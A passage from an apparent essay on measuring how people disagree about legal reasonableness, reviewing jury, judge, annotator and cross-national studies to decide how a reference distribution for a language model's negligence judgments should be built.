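Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein later studied this effect in more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 people in total. A jury's award was systematically higher than the median award its members had wanted before deliberating. The researchers suggested that arguments for a larger sum are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one. When juries rated severity instead of setting a dollar amount, deliberation made high ratings higher and low ratings lower.

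These experiments concern how to punish or compensate after a finding of fault, so they are only indirect evidence about reasonableness. But they suggest that asking for a yes-or-no verdict or a bounded rating is likely to give a more stable reference distribution than asking a question like "How much should the shop pay?"

### Judges and juries at the same trial

Experiments with mock jurors don't show whether trained judges would decide the same cases differently. Kalven and Zeisel compared juries' verdicts in real trials with what the trial judges said they would have decided without a jury. Their criminal sample covered 3,576 trials before 555 judges in the 1950s. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 of the felony trials from the four-court study.

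| Outcome | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Judges and juries agreed in 78 per cent of trials in the 1950s and 75 per cent half a century later. These figures count each hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal. If each hung jury counts as a disagreement with the judge, the rates fall to about 75 and 70 per cent.

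Much of the 75 per cent agreement could be due to chance, because judges and juries both favoured conviction in most trials. In the later sample, judges would have convicted in 81 per cent of trials and juries did so in 68 per cent. A judge and a jury who convicted at random at those rates would agree in 61 per cent of trials (0.81 × 0.68 + 0.19 × 0.32). The actual agreement was therefore only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Chance can raise a model's agreement with verdicts in the same way.

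Eisenberg and colleagues also asked judges to rate the strength of the evidence from one to seven. Judges and juries disagreed in 30 per cent of trials where the judge rated the evidence in the middle of the scale, and in 14 per cent where the judge thought it strong. In most of the disagreements, the judge would have convicted and the jury did not. This happened in 35 trials in the middle group, compared with ten in which only the jury convicted. The result was almost the same when the researchers used the jurors' ratings of the evidence instead.

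Complicated evidence and difficult law explained little of the disagreement. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that juries demand more proof than judges do before they convict. If so, judges and juries interpreted "reasonable doubt" differently. Agreement was close to 90 per cent in Los Angeles and Phoenix but about 65 per cent in the Bronx and Washington, and in Phoenix juries were, if anything, slightly more willing than judges to convict. Each court also tries a different mix of cases, so the differences between courts may come from the cases rather than the people deciding them.

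The judges' decisions in these studies were hypothetical and had no consequences for defendants. Each trial also had only one judge and one jury, so nobody knows whether a second judge or jury would have reached the same decision as the first. This makes it impossible to tell how much of the 25 per cent disagreement comes from differences between judges and juries as groups. Two judges watching the same trial might disagree nearly as often.

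Civil cases bear more directly on reasonableness. *How Judges View Civil Juries* cites Kalven and Zeisel's finding that 78 per cent of judges in civil cases would have reached the same verdict as the jury. For personal injury cases alone the figure was 79 per cent, and juries were no more inclined than judges to favor plaintiffs. Many personal injury claims are for negligence, so this is the most direct evidence from real courts, but it doesn't isolate judgments of care. A judge and jury might disagree about whether a driver ran a red light, or whether the crash caused an injury, even if they agree on how a reasonable driver behaves.

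Cases that reach trial are also unrepresentative of legal disputes. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Civil Justice Statistics* reports that 3 per cent of American state civil cases ended in a trial in 1992, and 2 per cent went to a jury. Both sides have good reason to settle when they can see who will win, so close cases should be overrepresented at trial. In the 75 largest counties in 2001, plaintiffs won about 53 per cent of jury trials, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Not all criminal trials are close, however. The judges in the replication rated the evidence for conviction as strong in 113 of 288 trials. People probably disagree more about cases that reach trial than about legal disputes in general, and disagreement at trial may be a poor guide to how much they would disagree about the everyday quarrels that people describe to a language model.

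### Judges compared with other judges

The most direct way to test whether judges agree is to give many of them the same file. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 federal judges in the north-eastern United States identical files on 20 convicted defendants and asked them to propose sentences. For one man convicted of extortion, the proposed sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine.

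This design can supply a reference distribution, but it lacks realism. The judges read documents, never saw the defendant, and knew that no one would serve the sentence they chose. Sentencing is also more like awarding damages than finding negligence, because a judge has to choose a number from a very wide range. Two judges might agree on how bad the extortion was but differ on how many years it deserved. Researchers have since used the same design for a question of law, asking 61 judges to decide which state's law applied to a dispute.

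Another approach is to compare judges' real decisions. If a court assigns cases at random, each judge should receive a similar mix over time, so a large difference in outcomes must come from the judges. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag applied this reasoning to American asylum decisions in *Refugee Roulette* (2007). In the Miami immigration court, Colombians had a 5 per cent chance of winning asylum before one judge and 88 per cent before another. Applicants must have a well-founded fear of persecution, and courts judge this partly by asking whether a reasonable person in the applicant's position would be afraid. This makes asylum cases more like negligence cases than sentencing is, though many depend on whether the judge believes the applicant's story.

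With random assignment, the decisions are real and the judges don't know that anyone is comparing them, but each case has only one judge. If two judges each grant asylum to half of their applicants, they might agree about every applicant, or they might disagree about every one because one favors political dissidents and the other favors people fleeing religious persecution. A gap as wide as Miami's guarantees that the two judges would disagree about most applicants, but we can't tell from it what share of a whole court would grant asylum to a particular person. A developer could use such data to show that judges differ, but not to set a target for a single case.

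In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) matched similar cases to try to approximate different judges deciding the same one. They studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in the Texas county that includes Houston. The magistrates chose between releasing a defendant without payment and requiring a cash bond. To require cash, they needed clear and convincing evidence that the defendant might flee or endanger the public, a standard that does not concern reasonable care.

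The researchers first asked whether simple rules could reproduce each magistrate's decisions. They used decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, earlier warrants and the type of charge. The accuracy of the best trees ranged from about 60 to 99 per cent, depending on the magistrate. The researchers then removed about 18 per cent of all cases because no good tree could predict them. After this exclusion, which makes the result less impressive, trees with at most five questions in a row matched at least 85 per cent of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

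Manchanda and colleagues defend the removal by citing 100 of these cases that they checked by hand. Every one involved a clerical error, a criminal record from elsewhere, or a detail that the magistrate heard but the database lacked. In one pair of family assault cases, the recorded facts were alike and the outcomes differed because one attack was more violent. Clerical errors are a good reason to drop a case, but the violence of an attack is not, because a standard exists to let judges consider such things. Removing those cases makes the magistrates look more rule-bound than they were.

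The trees also differed from one magistrate to another. Age mattered for all 21, while race, sex and homelessness mattered for only some. When the researchers applied two magistrates' trees to the same defendants, the predictions conflicted in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Because this figure is based on predictions, it does not mean that the magistrates themselves ruled differently on 94 per cent of young defendants.

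Manchanda and colleagues compared actual rulings by pairing each case with a similar one before the same magistrate and another before a different magistrate. Outcomes matched about 76 per cent of the time when the magistrate was the same and about 55 per cent of the time when the magistrates differed. Magistrates released only 17.5 per cent of defendants without payment, and two magistrates who each released that share at random would agree 71 per cent of the time. This makes 50 per cent the wrong benchmark for chance agreement, though the researchers describe the 55 per cent figure as close to random guessing. That figure must therefore depend partly on how much the magistrates' release rates differed and on which cases the researchers paired.

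Cases with similar records can differ in ways the records don't show, as the two assaults did, so neither percentage measures disagreement about the same case. But these differences should lower agreement in both comparisons. The gap of about 21 percentage points is therefore better evidence than either figure alone that magistrates differ from one another, provided the pairs in both comparisons were equally well matched.

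## Separating differences of values from noise

Even a single Texas magistrate sometimes ruled differently on two similar cases. The records may have left out a fact that mattered, or the magistrate might have decided the same case differently on another day. A split among jurors can also be ambiguous. Of the hundred jurors who judged the spill, sixty might be firmly convinced that the shop was negligent and forty that it was not. Or all hundred might be torn, each with a 60 per cent chance of finding negligence on any given day.

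One round of verdicts would look much the same whether the jurors were firm or torn. If researchers asked everyone again a month later, none of the firm jurors would change their answer, but about 48 of the torn ones would. The firm jurors may differ in their values, such as how much trouble a shop should take to protect its customers. The torn jurors just find the case close, so a developer would be wrong to treat their split as a disagreement between two groups with different values.

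### Level, pattern and occasion

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) divides unwanted variation into three parts. Level noise is a difference in average severity, as when one judge generally gives longer sentences than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, so two equally severe judges may rank the same cases differently. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days (strategy+business, *How noisy is your company*).

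Suppose two jurors, Ruth and Dan, score from 0 to 10 how careless a shop was. In January they score two cases, the spill and an icy doorstep. They score both again in June, when they have forgotten their first answers.

| Juror | Spill, January | Spill, June | Doorstep, January | Doorstep, June | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Dan | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

The overall average is 5, and each juror's own average is one point away from it, so the level part of the variance is 1² = 1. Both cases also average 5. If severity were the only difference between the jurors, Ruth would give each case about 6. In fact she averages 8 for the spill and 4 for the doorstep, two points off each time, and Dan is two points off in the opposite directions. The pattern part is therefore 2² = 4. Each single score is one point from that juror's own average for that case, which makes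 the occasion part 1² = 1. Together they equal the variance of the scores within a case, averaged over the two cases:

1 (level) + 4 (pattern) + 1 (occasion) = 6.

A researcher with only the January scores would see averages of 7 and 3 and conclude that Ruth was far harsher than Dan. With only the June scores, the researcher would see two averages of 5 and find no difference in severity.

The number of judgments therefore limits which kinds of noise researchers can separate. In a 1977 survey described in Econlib's review of *Noise*, 47 judges proposed sentences ranging from thirty days to five years for the same burglary. Because each judge sentenced only one case, once, nobody can tell whether the judge who chose five years was always severe, especially hard on burglars or having a bad day. When many judges each decide the same set of cases once, as in the Second Circuit study, researchers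 can estimate level noise but can't separate occasion noise from pattern noise. To do that, they need the same people to judge the same cases at least twice.

Few studies collect such repeats. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's essay *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021) describes the effects of mood, fatigue and weather on sentencing as modest but detectable. Interpretive work may be less stable. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments, label what each segment did in the story, and repeat the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently in every myth. Both readings went through much the same sequence of labels but started one step apart, so the changes weren't random. The study covers only one reader of unusual texts, but a juror could similarly see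 the same facts twice and describe them differently.

Timing may matter even when nobody repeats a judgment. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) grouped tweets by the time between the first and last annotator's label. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of each other and about 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. The gaps were longest in the later batches, when the annotators were under academic pressure, so the delay itself may not have caused the lower agreement. A kappa of 0.98 is also surprisingly high for judgments of tone, and might mean that some annotators were working side by side.

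Asking people to judge the same case again can separate passing moods from stable differences, but a stable difference need not be one of values. *How Do People Come to Judge What Is "Reasonable"?* proposes that people's social circumstances give them different information, which shapes what they expect of others. A juror who has worked in a supermarket may know how quickly staff usually reach a spill, and she would give the same verdict in January and June. If the other jurors learned what she knows, they might agree with her. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the missing facts and checking whether they disagree less.

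### Estimating disagreement from judges' rates

Court records rarely show two judges deciding the same case, but they do show how often each judge finds for one side. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, works out what those rates reveal when judges receive comparable cases. Suppose one judge finds liability in 30 per cent of cases and another in 50 per cent. Call the percentage of cases in which both would find liability x. The first judge alone finds it in 30 − x per cent and the second alone in 50 − x per cent, so they differ on

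(30 − x) + (50 − x) = 80 − 2x per cent of cases.

The overlap x can't be larger than 30, the lower of the two rates, so the judges differ on at least 20 per cent of cases. It could be as small as zero, and then they differ on 80 per cent. For any two rates p and q, written as fractions, the minimum disagreement is the gap between them and the maximum is the smaller of p + q and 2 − (p + q). The second expression applies when the rates add up to more than 1, because the judges must then both find liability in some cases.

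Fischman checks the method on two justices of the US Supreme Court, who do vote on the same cases. From 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 per cent of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62 per cent. Those rates are consistent with disagreement in 33 to 91 per cent of cases. The two justices actually disagreed in 41 per cent, which is near the minimum because Thomas seldom cast a liberal vote when Ginsburg cast a conservative one.

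Trial judges may not always rank cases in the same order. Settlement removes the easiest disputes, and judges who would mostly agree on how to rank all disputes may disagree about the close ones that remain. Two judges' grant rates leave only a narrow range for how often they disagree when those rates are extreme. If their caseloads were alike, the two Miami judges who granted asylum to 5 and 88 per cent of Colombians must have disagreed on between 83 and 93 per cent of those cases.

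Fischman estimates disagreement across a whole court by averaging over all pairs of judges. He used 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003, where one judge granted 2 per cent and another 89 per cent. Two judges picked at random would disagree on between 29 and 52 per cent of the claims. More detailed records can raise the minimum. *Judicial Errors* uses the several stages of Canadian refugee appeals to show that decision-makers would disagree on at least 17 per cent of them, two and a half times the estimate from existing methods.

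Fischman also calculates the minimum share of the New York claims that the judges must have decided wrongly. If every claim had exactly one correct answer, they got at least 20 per cent wrong. If the law left a fifth of the claims open, the minimum falls to 10 per cent. The decisions could all be correct only if the law left at least 84 per cent of the claims open. The records fit all these combinations, so choosing between them requires a theory of law. Someone who thinks every case has a right answer would count some decisions as mistakes that someone who shares Hart's view of standards could accept as legitimate choices.

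### Sampling error

Even if every juror had a fixed opinion, a small sample could misstate how many hold it. If n randomly chosen jurors give a share p, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A 60 per cent share from 12 jurors has a margin of error of about 28 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 88 per cent. With 100 jurors the margin is about 10 points, and reducing it to 5 takes roughly 370. The formula for this margin is only rough for a group as small as 12, but even if the population is split exactly in half, 12 random jurors will divide 8 to 4 or more unevenly about 39 per cent of the time.

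Adding jurors shrinks the margin of error but not the disagreement itself. Questioning a small group repeatedly does not make up for its size. If 12 jurors with firm views each judge the spill ten times, their 120 answers still represent only 12 people. A study with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between recruiting more people, which gives a better estimate of the share who hold each view, and repeating the question, which shows how much of the split comes from firm differences rather than noise.

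### Mistakes that a whole group shares

Researchers who measure only disagreement will miss any error that everyone makes. Fischman imagines a court whose two judges agree on every case and are always wrong. When a third judge who is always right joins them, disagreement rises and the rate of error falls.

Hindsight is a likely source of shared error in negligence cases, because jurors normally learn about a risk only after someone has been hurt. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this on 76 Stanford undergraduates, using a 30-minute recording with slides. In the scenario, a city could pay an operator $100,000 each winter to watch its drawbridge, in case ice or loose boats jammed beneath it and caused a $1 million flood. Under the instructions, the precaution was therefore worth taking if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent.

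One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting before any flood, and 24 per cent chose to hire the operator. Others heard nearly identical evidence at a trial, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery, and 57 per cent held the city liable. In one version of the trial, the judge warned that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and told jurors to imagine other ways events could have turned out. The warning made almost no difference. Of the jurors who heard it, 56 per cent found the city liable, compared with 58 per cent of those who did not.

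The amount of disagreement would not have revealed the shift. Two people picked at random from the planning group would disagree about 36 per cent of the time, and two from the trial groups about 49 per cent. If hindsight had raised the share from 24 to 76 per cent, the rate of disagreement would again have been about 36 per cent, even though the majority had switched sides.

The experiment was small, and a planning meeting differs from a trial in more than timing, because a trial is also an occasion for assigning blame. Jurors also received no instruction on the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that participants may have decided first and then picked a probability to match. Among those who favored the precaution, average estimates of the risk were similar before and after the flood (16 and 18 per cent).

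The philosopher Markus Kneer doubts that all such effects are errors. In *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* (2022), he asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how reasonable it was for a shipping owner to have his safety systems checked every six months. The average was 5.43 before they knew the outcome and 4.09 after they learned that a ship had sunk and spilled its oil. In another experiment, a doctor prescribed a drug with a stated 3 per cent risk of liver damage. Ratings fell from 5.48 to 4.51 when the damage occurred, even among people who still put the risk at 3 per cent, so a changed risk estimate can't explain the fall.

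Kneer argues that the ordinary concept of reasonableness must include how things turned out, because people revise their first rating and would not do so if they considered the outcome irrelevant. The legal concept does not include it, because the law judges people on what they could have known when they acted. On this account, jurors apply their own concept correctly, and courts are wrong to assume it matches the law's.

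Experiments on negligence weaken this argument. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen asked people to judge a farmer who spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. People who read that a flood had killed a worker and two children thought the farmer more negligent than people who read that no flood had come. But when others saw both versions, about 80 per cent rated the two farmers equally negligent. Kneer and Skoczen conclude that the effect on negligence is a bias, which people correct when they can compare the cases. Punishment was an exception, as only about half gave both farmers the same rating.

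People who estimated the risk of a flood in advance still raised their estimate after reading that one had happened. Kneer and Skoczen count that as part of the bias, but a similar change of mind is Kneer's main evidence that ratings of reasonableness are not biased. A fairer test would show people two shipping owners who differ only in luck and ask whether both acted reasonably. Kneer has since gathered data from more than 7,400 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, and treats bias as one possible explanation in the abstract of *The outcome-sensitivity of “reasonable”*.

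People also disagreed more when the outcome was bad. In the shipping case the standard deviation of ratings rose from 1.48 before the accident to 1.99 after it, and in the medical case from 1.27 to 1.76. Some people may react strongly to harm while others ignore it, although ratings near the top of a scale also have less room to vary.

A developer who collects verdicts on the spill has to decide whether to mention that a customer slipped. Describing both possible outcomes before saying which one happened is an easy safeguard against the outcome swaying those verdicts. When Kneer and Skoczen did this, the outcome's effect on judgments of negligence became too small to distinguish from chance.

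### When annotators disagree

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem with annotators, the people who label examples for training and testing models. Traditionally, researchers assume that each example has one correct label and treat other answers as mistakes. In 2022 the computational linguist Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for differences that are plausible and meaningful. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) uses the term but does not class all variation in advance as either signal or noise.

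*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes error from variation by the reason for a label. A label is an error if the annotator was careless, misunderstood the instructions or struggled with a faulty interface, and variation if the task was ambiguous or subjective. The paper cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between model answers. Annotators disagreed on over 30 per cent of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

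To classify a label this way, researchers need to know why someone chose it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, and explained each answer. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

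The results depended on the definition of error. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error, differences between sentence pairs mattered most, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale, compared with 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for rounds. When they counted only answers that the annotator later rejected, the pairs hardly mattered (0.05) and the annotators mattered much more (1.19), though four people are too few to measure that precisely. On ambiguous pairs, the odds of a departure from consensus were about nine times as high, but the odds that annotators would reject their own answer were about a third lower. The first figure is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguous pairs from the annotations. Still, annotators who departed from the consensus on an ambiguous pair seem mostly to have intended their answers.

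Chew and colleagues also propose a test based on who accepts whose answers. If everyone struggles with the same few examples, the annotators are probably all trying to find the same truth. If certain pairs keep accepting each other's reasoning and rejecting other people's, the group probably contains distinct points of view.

Researchers could adapt both methods to the spill by asking jurors for their reasons and showing them those reasons, without names, two months later. A juror who had misread ten minutes as ten hours would presumably reject her verdict, while one who thinks shops owe customers constant attention would keep hers. But a juror swayed by hindsight would probably keep hers too, since she would still know that the customer fell.

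## Whose judgments make up the reference distribution

If the hundred jurors hold distinct points of view, the split over the spill depends on how many people of each kind the researcher recruits. Suppose a fifth of the public are older people who fear a fall, and 80 per cent of them find the shop negligent, compared with 55 per cent of everyone else. Then 60 per cent of the whole public find the shop negligent (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 55). The researcher would get 67.5 per cent if she gave the two groups equal weight, and 80 per cent if she asked only the older people.

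A developer could build the reference distribution from the judgments of judges, jurors who sat on real cases, people courts can call for jury service, the national public, people affected by the conduct, or people in several countries. Not choosing a group isn't neutral, because models already answer more like some demographic groups than others.

### The national public and its dissenters

A police chase in Georgia let researchers compare a court's idea of a reasonable juror with the answers of actual people. Victor Harris fled after police clocked him at 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone. After about nine miles, Officer Timothy Scott rammed his car, and the crash left Harris paralysed from the neck down. Harris sued over the use of force. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the police video discredited his account so completely that no reasonable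 jury could believe it, and they ended the case without a trial. Justice John Paul Stevens thought the same video supported Harris.

The Court posted the video online. Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed it to about 1,350 American adults and asked them to judge the case as jurors would. About three quarters agreed that the danger Harris posed justified ramming his car. They were much more evenly divided over whether the chase was worth the risk to the public, and 45 per cent said it was not.

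The researchers then used a statistical model to predict the answers of four imaginary jurors. Ron is a rich, conservative white businessman from Arizona who respects authority and dislikes government interference. Linda is a Black liberal Democrat from Pennsylvania with a modest salary and strongly egalitarian values. Bernie is a white, left-wing professor in Vermont, and Pat is average in every respect.

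| People like | Ramming was justified | Chase was not worth the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ron | 87% | 24% |
| Pat | 78% | 44% |
| Bernie | 42% | 73% |
| Linda | 36% | 77% |

A model calibrated to the whole public would judge the ramming unjustified about a quarter of the time, while one calibrated to people like Linda would do so nearly two thirds of the time.

The table exaggerates how far ordinary groups differ, because Ron, Bernie and Linda each combine several traits that shift opinion in the same direction. Single traits had smaller effects. On a six-point scale of agreement that the force was justified, Republicans averaged 4.8 and Democrats 4.1, while white participants averaged 4.6 and Black participants 3.5. Race, party, income, values and the other measured characteristics together explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in that rating. As in the mock trial about the plasterer,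 much of the disagreement was between people with similar backgrounds. Participants saw only the video and a list of agreed facts, so the shares describe their views before any argument or deliberation.

Only about 80 people, 6 per cent of the sample, were African American. Kahan and colleagues gave their answers extra weight in the overall figures to match the American population. This corrects the group's share of the total but doesn't make up for its small sample. If those 80 people happened to be unrepresentative of African Americans, weighting would magnify the error.

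Kahan and colleagues argue that the Court was wrong to call the dissenters unreasonable. They say people who share experiences and values deserve a hearing in the jury room even if most of the country disagrees with them, and that denying them one makes the law look partisan. They accept that judges might have other reasons to keep such cases from juries, such as avoiding contradictory verdicts. But they also think people tend to see disputed facts in ways that support their group's values, which would affect those who sided with the police as well as those who sided with Harris. A shared outlook may therefore explain why a group dissents without showing that the group saw the chase accurately.

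### Judges and other legal experts

Judges might offer a target free of this problem if their training teaches them to set their own values aside. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested whether it does, using 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Each participant decided two imaginary cases in which a statute was ambiguous.

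In one case, the defendants had left 400 large, reusable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve, where the law banned depositing "junk" or "debris". Half of the participants read that the defendants were helping people who crossed the border illegally, and the other half read that they were building a fence to keep such people out. The defendants' purpose had no bearing on whether a water container is debris, but it affected the public's judgments. Among people who favored clear social ranks and individual responsibility, 77 per cent found that the aid workers had broken the law, and 41 per cent found that the builders had. Among people with egalitarian and communal values, 52 per cent found that the aid workers had broken the law, and 74 per cent found that the builders had.

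The second case concerned a police officer who leaked information to a family-planning center that supported abortion in one version and opposed it in the other. Across both cases, changing the identity of the people involved shifted the public's verdicts by an average of 22 percentage points (margin of error ±6) in the direction their values predicted. The estimate for judges was −5 points (±12). A small effect on judges remains possible, but one as large as the public's looks unlikely. Lawyers resembled judges, while students showed some of the public's bias.

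Judges also answered differently from the public. In the version about aid workers, 65 per cent of the public found a violation, whereas a clear majority of judges found none. A developer who replaced the public with judges would therefore get a narrower distribution of answers, with the majority finding no violation.

These results may not extend to reasonable care. Both cases were about what a statute meant, a question lawyers are trained to answer. When Kahan and colleagues asked about the risks of climate change, legal marijuana and other contested matters, the judges divided along cultural lines, as the public did. Deciding whether a wet floor is dangerous enough to justify leaving a till unattended seems more like assessing a risk than reading a statute, though people's politics probably matter less for spills than for marijuana. Judges also differ in severity, so a handful of them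 would be a poor sample even of judges.

Legal experts also differ in their ideas of reasonableness. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of more than 600 American law professors about what should inform legal judgments of reasonableness. About 84 per cent accepted or leaned towards what is ordinary or customary, 70 per cent what is good, and 40 per cent what is efficient. The paper also cites Jaeger's pilot study of a small class of students taking joint degrees in law and economics. Almost all the students applied a purely economic test to the negligence cases in which cost made little difference to lay people's judgments.

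### People affected by the conduct

Sexual harassment law raises the question of whether the people most exposed to some conduct should set the standard for judging it. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a US federal appeals court asked whether a reasonable woman would consider the conduct severe or pervasive enough to change her working conditions. Supporters of this test argue that most victims are women, and that a neutral standard could excuse harassment wherever workplaces commonly tolerate it. Opponents object that women differ, so a court that refers to "the reasonable woman" may replace one stereotype with another.

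According to *Gender and the definition of sexual harassment*, a review of 79 studies, the court implicitly relied on research suggesting that men and women define harassment differently. The difference is real but small. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Gender Differences in Perceptions of Sexual Harassment* (Rotundo, Nguyen and Sackett, 2001) combined 62 studies and found that women called more conduct harassment than men did, by 0.30 standard deviations. *An Updated Examination of Gender Differences in Sexual Harassment Perception* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found a gap of 0.33 standard deviations, using 72 studies with 27,767 participants.

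If people's thresholds follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.33 means that when half of men would call an incident harassment, about 63 per cent of women would. A sample with equal numbers of men and women would give about 56 per cent. Asking only women would raise the target by six or seven points in a close case, and by less where nearly everyone agrees. For these judgments, the choice between women and the general public matters less than the legal dispute might suggest.

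The date of the survey may matter too. Zhou and colleagues repeated the questions from two older studies and found that both men and women now label more conduct as harassment, although the gap between them has not changed. A reference distribution built from the older answers would understate how many men and women would call the conduct harassment today.

Under *Ellison*, men could still decide a woman's sexual harassment claim, but they had to consider the conduct from a woman's point of view. A developer who wants to follow the case could survey women, or could ask everyone how a reasonable woman would see the incident. The two methods could give different answers, since men may misjudge how women would react.

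How quickly the shop cleans up affects both customers, who risk a fall, and cashiers, who are under pressure to do two jobs at once. A sample of customers alone would leave out people who know what burden a faster clean-up puts on staff.

### People in other countries

Tobia and colleagues also repeated Tobia's earlier experiment on averages and ideals, using 33 quantities, with 2,351 people in Brazil, Colombia, Germany, India, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United States. In nine of the ten countries, the median reasonable quantity fell between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, for at least 85 per cent of the questions. In India, the figure was 30 per cent. The median Indian answer for the "ideal" percentage of pupils who suffer bullying was also higher than the median for the average, which suggests that some participants misunderstood the questions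 or the translation. Counting ties also raised the overall result. Without them, the Lithuanian figure fell from 100 per cent to 48.5, though the figures for the eight countries other than India and Lithuania stayed above half.

The quantities varied much more than this pattern did. The median reasonable notice before a landlord enters a flat was 48 hours in Germany and 24 in the United States, so 36 hours' notice would fall short of the German median but exceed the American one. The median reasonable number of loud events a year at a sports field near homes was 20 in Italy and 10 in the United States. People everywhere may use the same concept and still reach different verdicts, because they differ about what is usual or ideal.

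Tobia and colleagues warn against reading these gaps as differences between national attitudes. The Colombian participants took part for extra course credit and were 22 years old on average, while the Dutch came from a commercial panel and averaged 46. Three quarters of the Lithuanian participants were men, and the Lithuanian translation of a question about unexpected building costs asked for answers in tens of thousands of dollars. A developer could use the study to test whether a model's estimate of a reasonable quantity lies between the average and the ideal, but not to set a target for Italians or Germans. The published medians also don't show how much people within each country disagreed.

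An experiment in Poland compared 218 lay people with 53 legal experts. The quantity judged reasonable fell between the average and the ideal, or matched one of them, on 97 per cent of questions for the lay people and 85 per cent for the experts. Lay people and experts sometimes differed on amounts; for example, the experts put a reasonable attorney's fee a quarter higher. Each expert median comes from only about 18 people because the experiment divided participants into three groups.

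### Jurors as representatives or individuals

A developer might pick the jury pool because the law already trusts juries to apply these standards, but legal theorists disagree about whose view a juror should express. Lee (2018), in *The Criminal Jury, Moral Judgments, and Political Representation*, discusses a Texas law that allows parents to use force they reasonably believe is necessary to discipline a child. Suppose two jurors agree about exactly what a father did. One finds his belief reasonable, as most people in the community would, but the other finds it unreasonable because she holds a minority view of corporal punishment. Should she vote for her own view or the majority's?

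People often call jurors the conscience, representatives or fiduciaries of the community, which suggests that they should follow the majority. Lee considers several arguments for that conclusion, including democracy and the need for people to have fair notice of what the law will punish, but he concludes that jurors should vote as individuals. He thinks the idea that jurors represent the community either fails to show that they must copy its opinion or conflicts with their duty to decide fairly and accurately. Lee writes about criminal trials, and the argument about fair notice of punishment has less force in an ordinary negligence case, where the defendant usually pays only compensation.

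Each theory implies a different survey. If jurors should apply the majority's view, researchers would ask what most people in the area think about the spill. Participants who guessed correctly would all answer that the shop was negligent, and the 60–40 split would disappear. The result would depend on how well participants know their neighbors' views.

If a jury should represent the community by resembling it, researchers would ask people for their own verdicts and weight each group by its share of the local population, which would preserve their disagreement. Another theory treats the jury as a fiduciary, which acts for other people's benefit as a trustee does. Trustees don't normally poll the people they serve, so this theory gives no obvious weights, though it would be a reason to check whether the majority's verdict neglects the interests of a smaller group.

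Lee values individual voting partly because it brings diverse viewpoints to the jury room. This is a reason to recruit extra people from small groups, so that a survey doesn't miss their reasoning, but not to count them more heavily in the final share. If researchers interview as many former cashiers as everyone else combined, they must reduce the cashiers' weight to their share of the population before reporting what the public thinks.

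### How jury selection changes the group

Seated jurors are not a random sample of the community. American courts draw names mainly from lists of voters and licensed drivers, and non-citizens cannot serve. Judges excuse some people for hardship and dismiss others who seem unable to be fair. The lawyers can then strike a limited number of the remaining people without giving a reason, though not because of race or sex. In criminal cases, the Constitution requires courts to draw the pool from a fair cross-section of the community, but the seated jury need not resemble the community.

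Strikes can shift the split even when both sides have the same number. Suppose 20 people remain, and 12 would find the shop negligent while eight would not. If each side strikes four opponents, that leaves eight who favor the customer and four who favor the shop, so the share who would find negligence rises from 60 to 67 per cent.

Real lawyers cannot identify unfavorable jurors so reliably. Even long questionnaires predicted verdicts only weakly in the mock trial about the plasterer, and lawyers often know less about prospective jurors. But they may recognize people with the most extreme views, and removing those people at both extremes would make seated jurors more alike than the pool. A developer who wants to forecast real juries should therefore imitate the selection process, while one who wants to measure disagreement in the community should survey people before lawyers strike anyone.

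## Combining many verdicts into one standard

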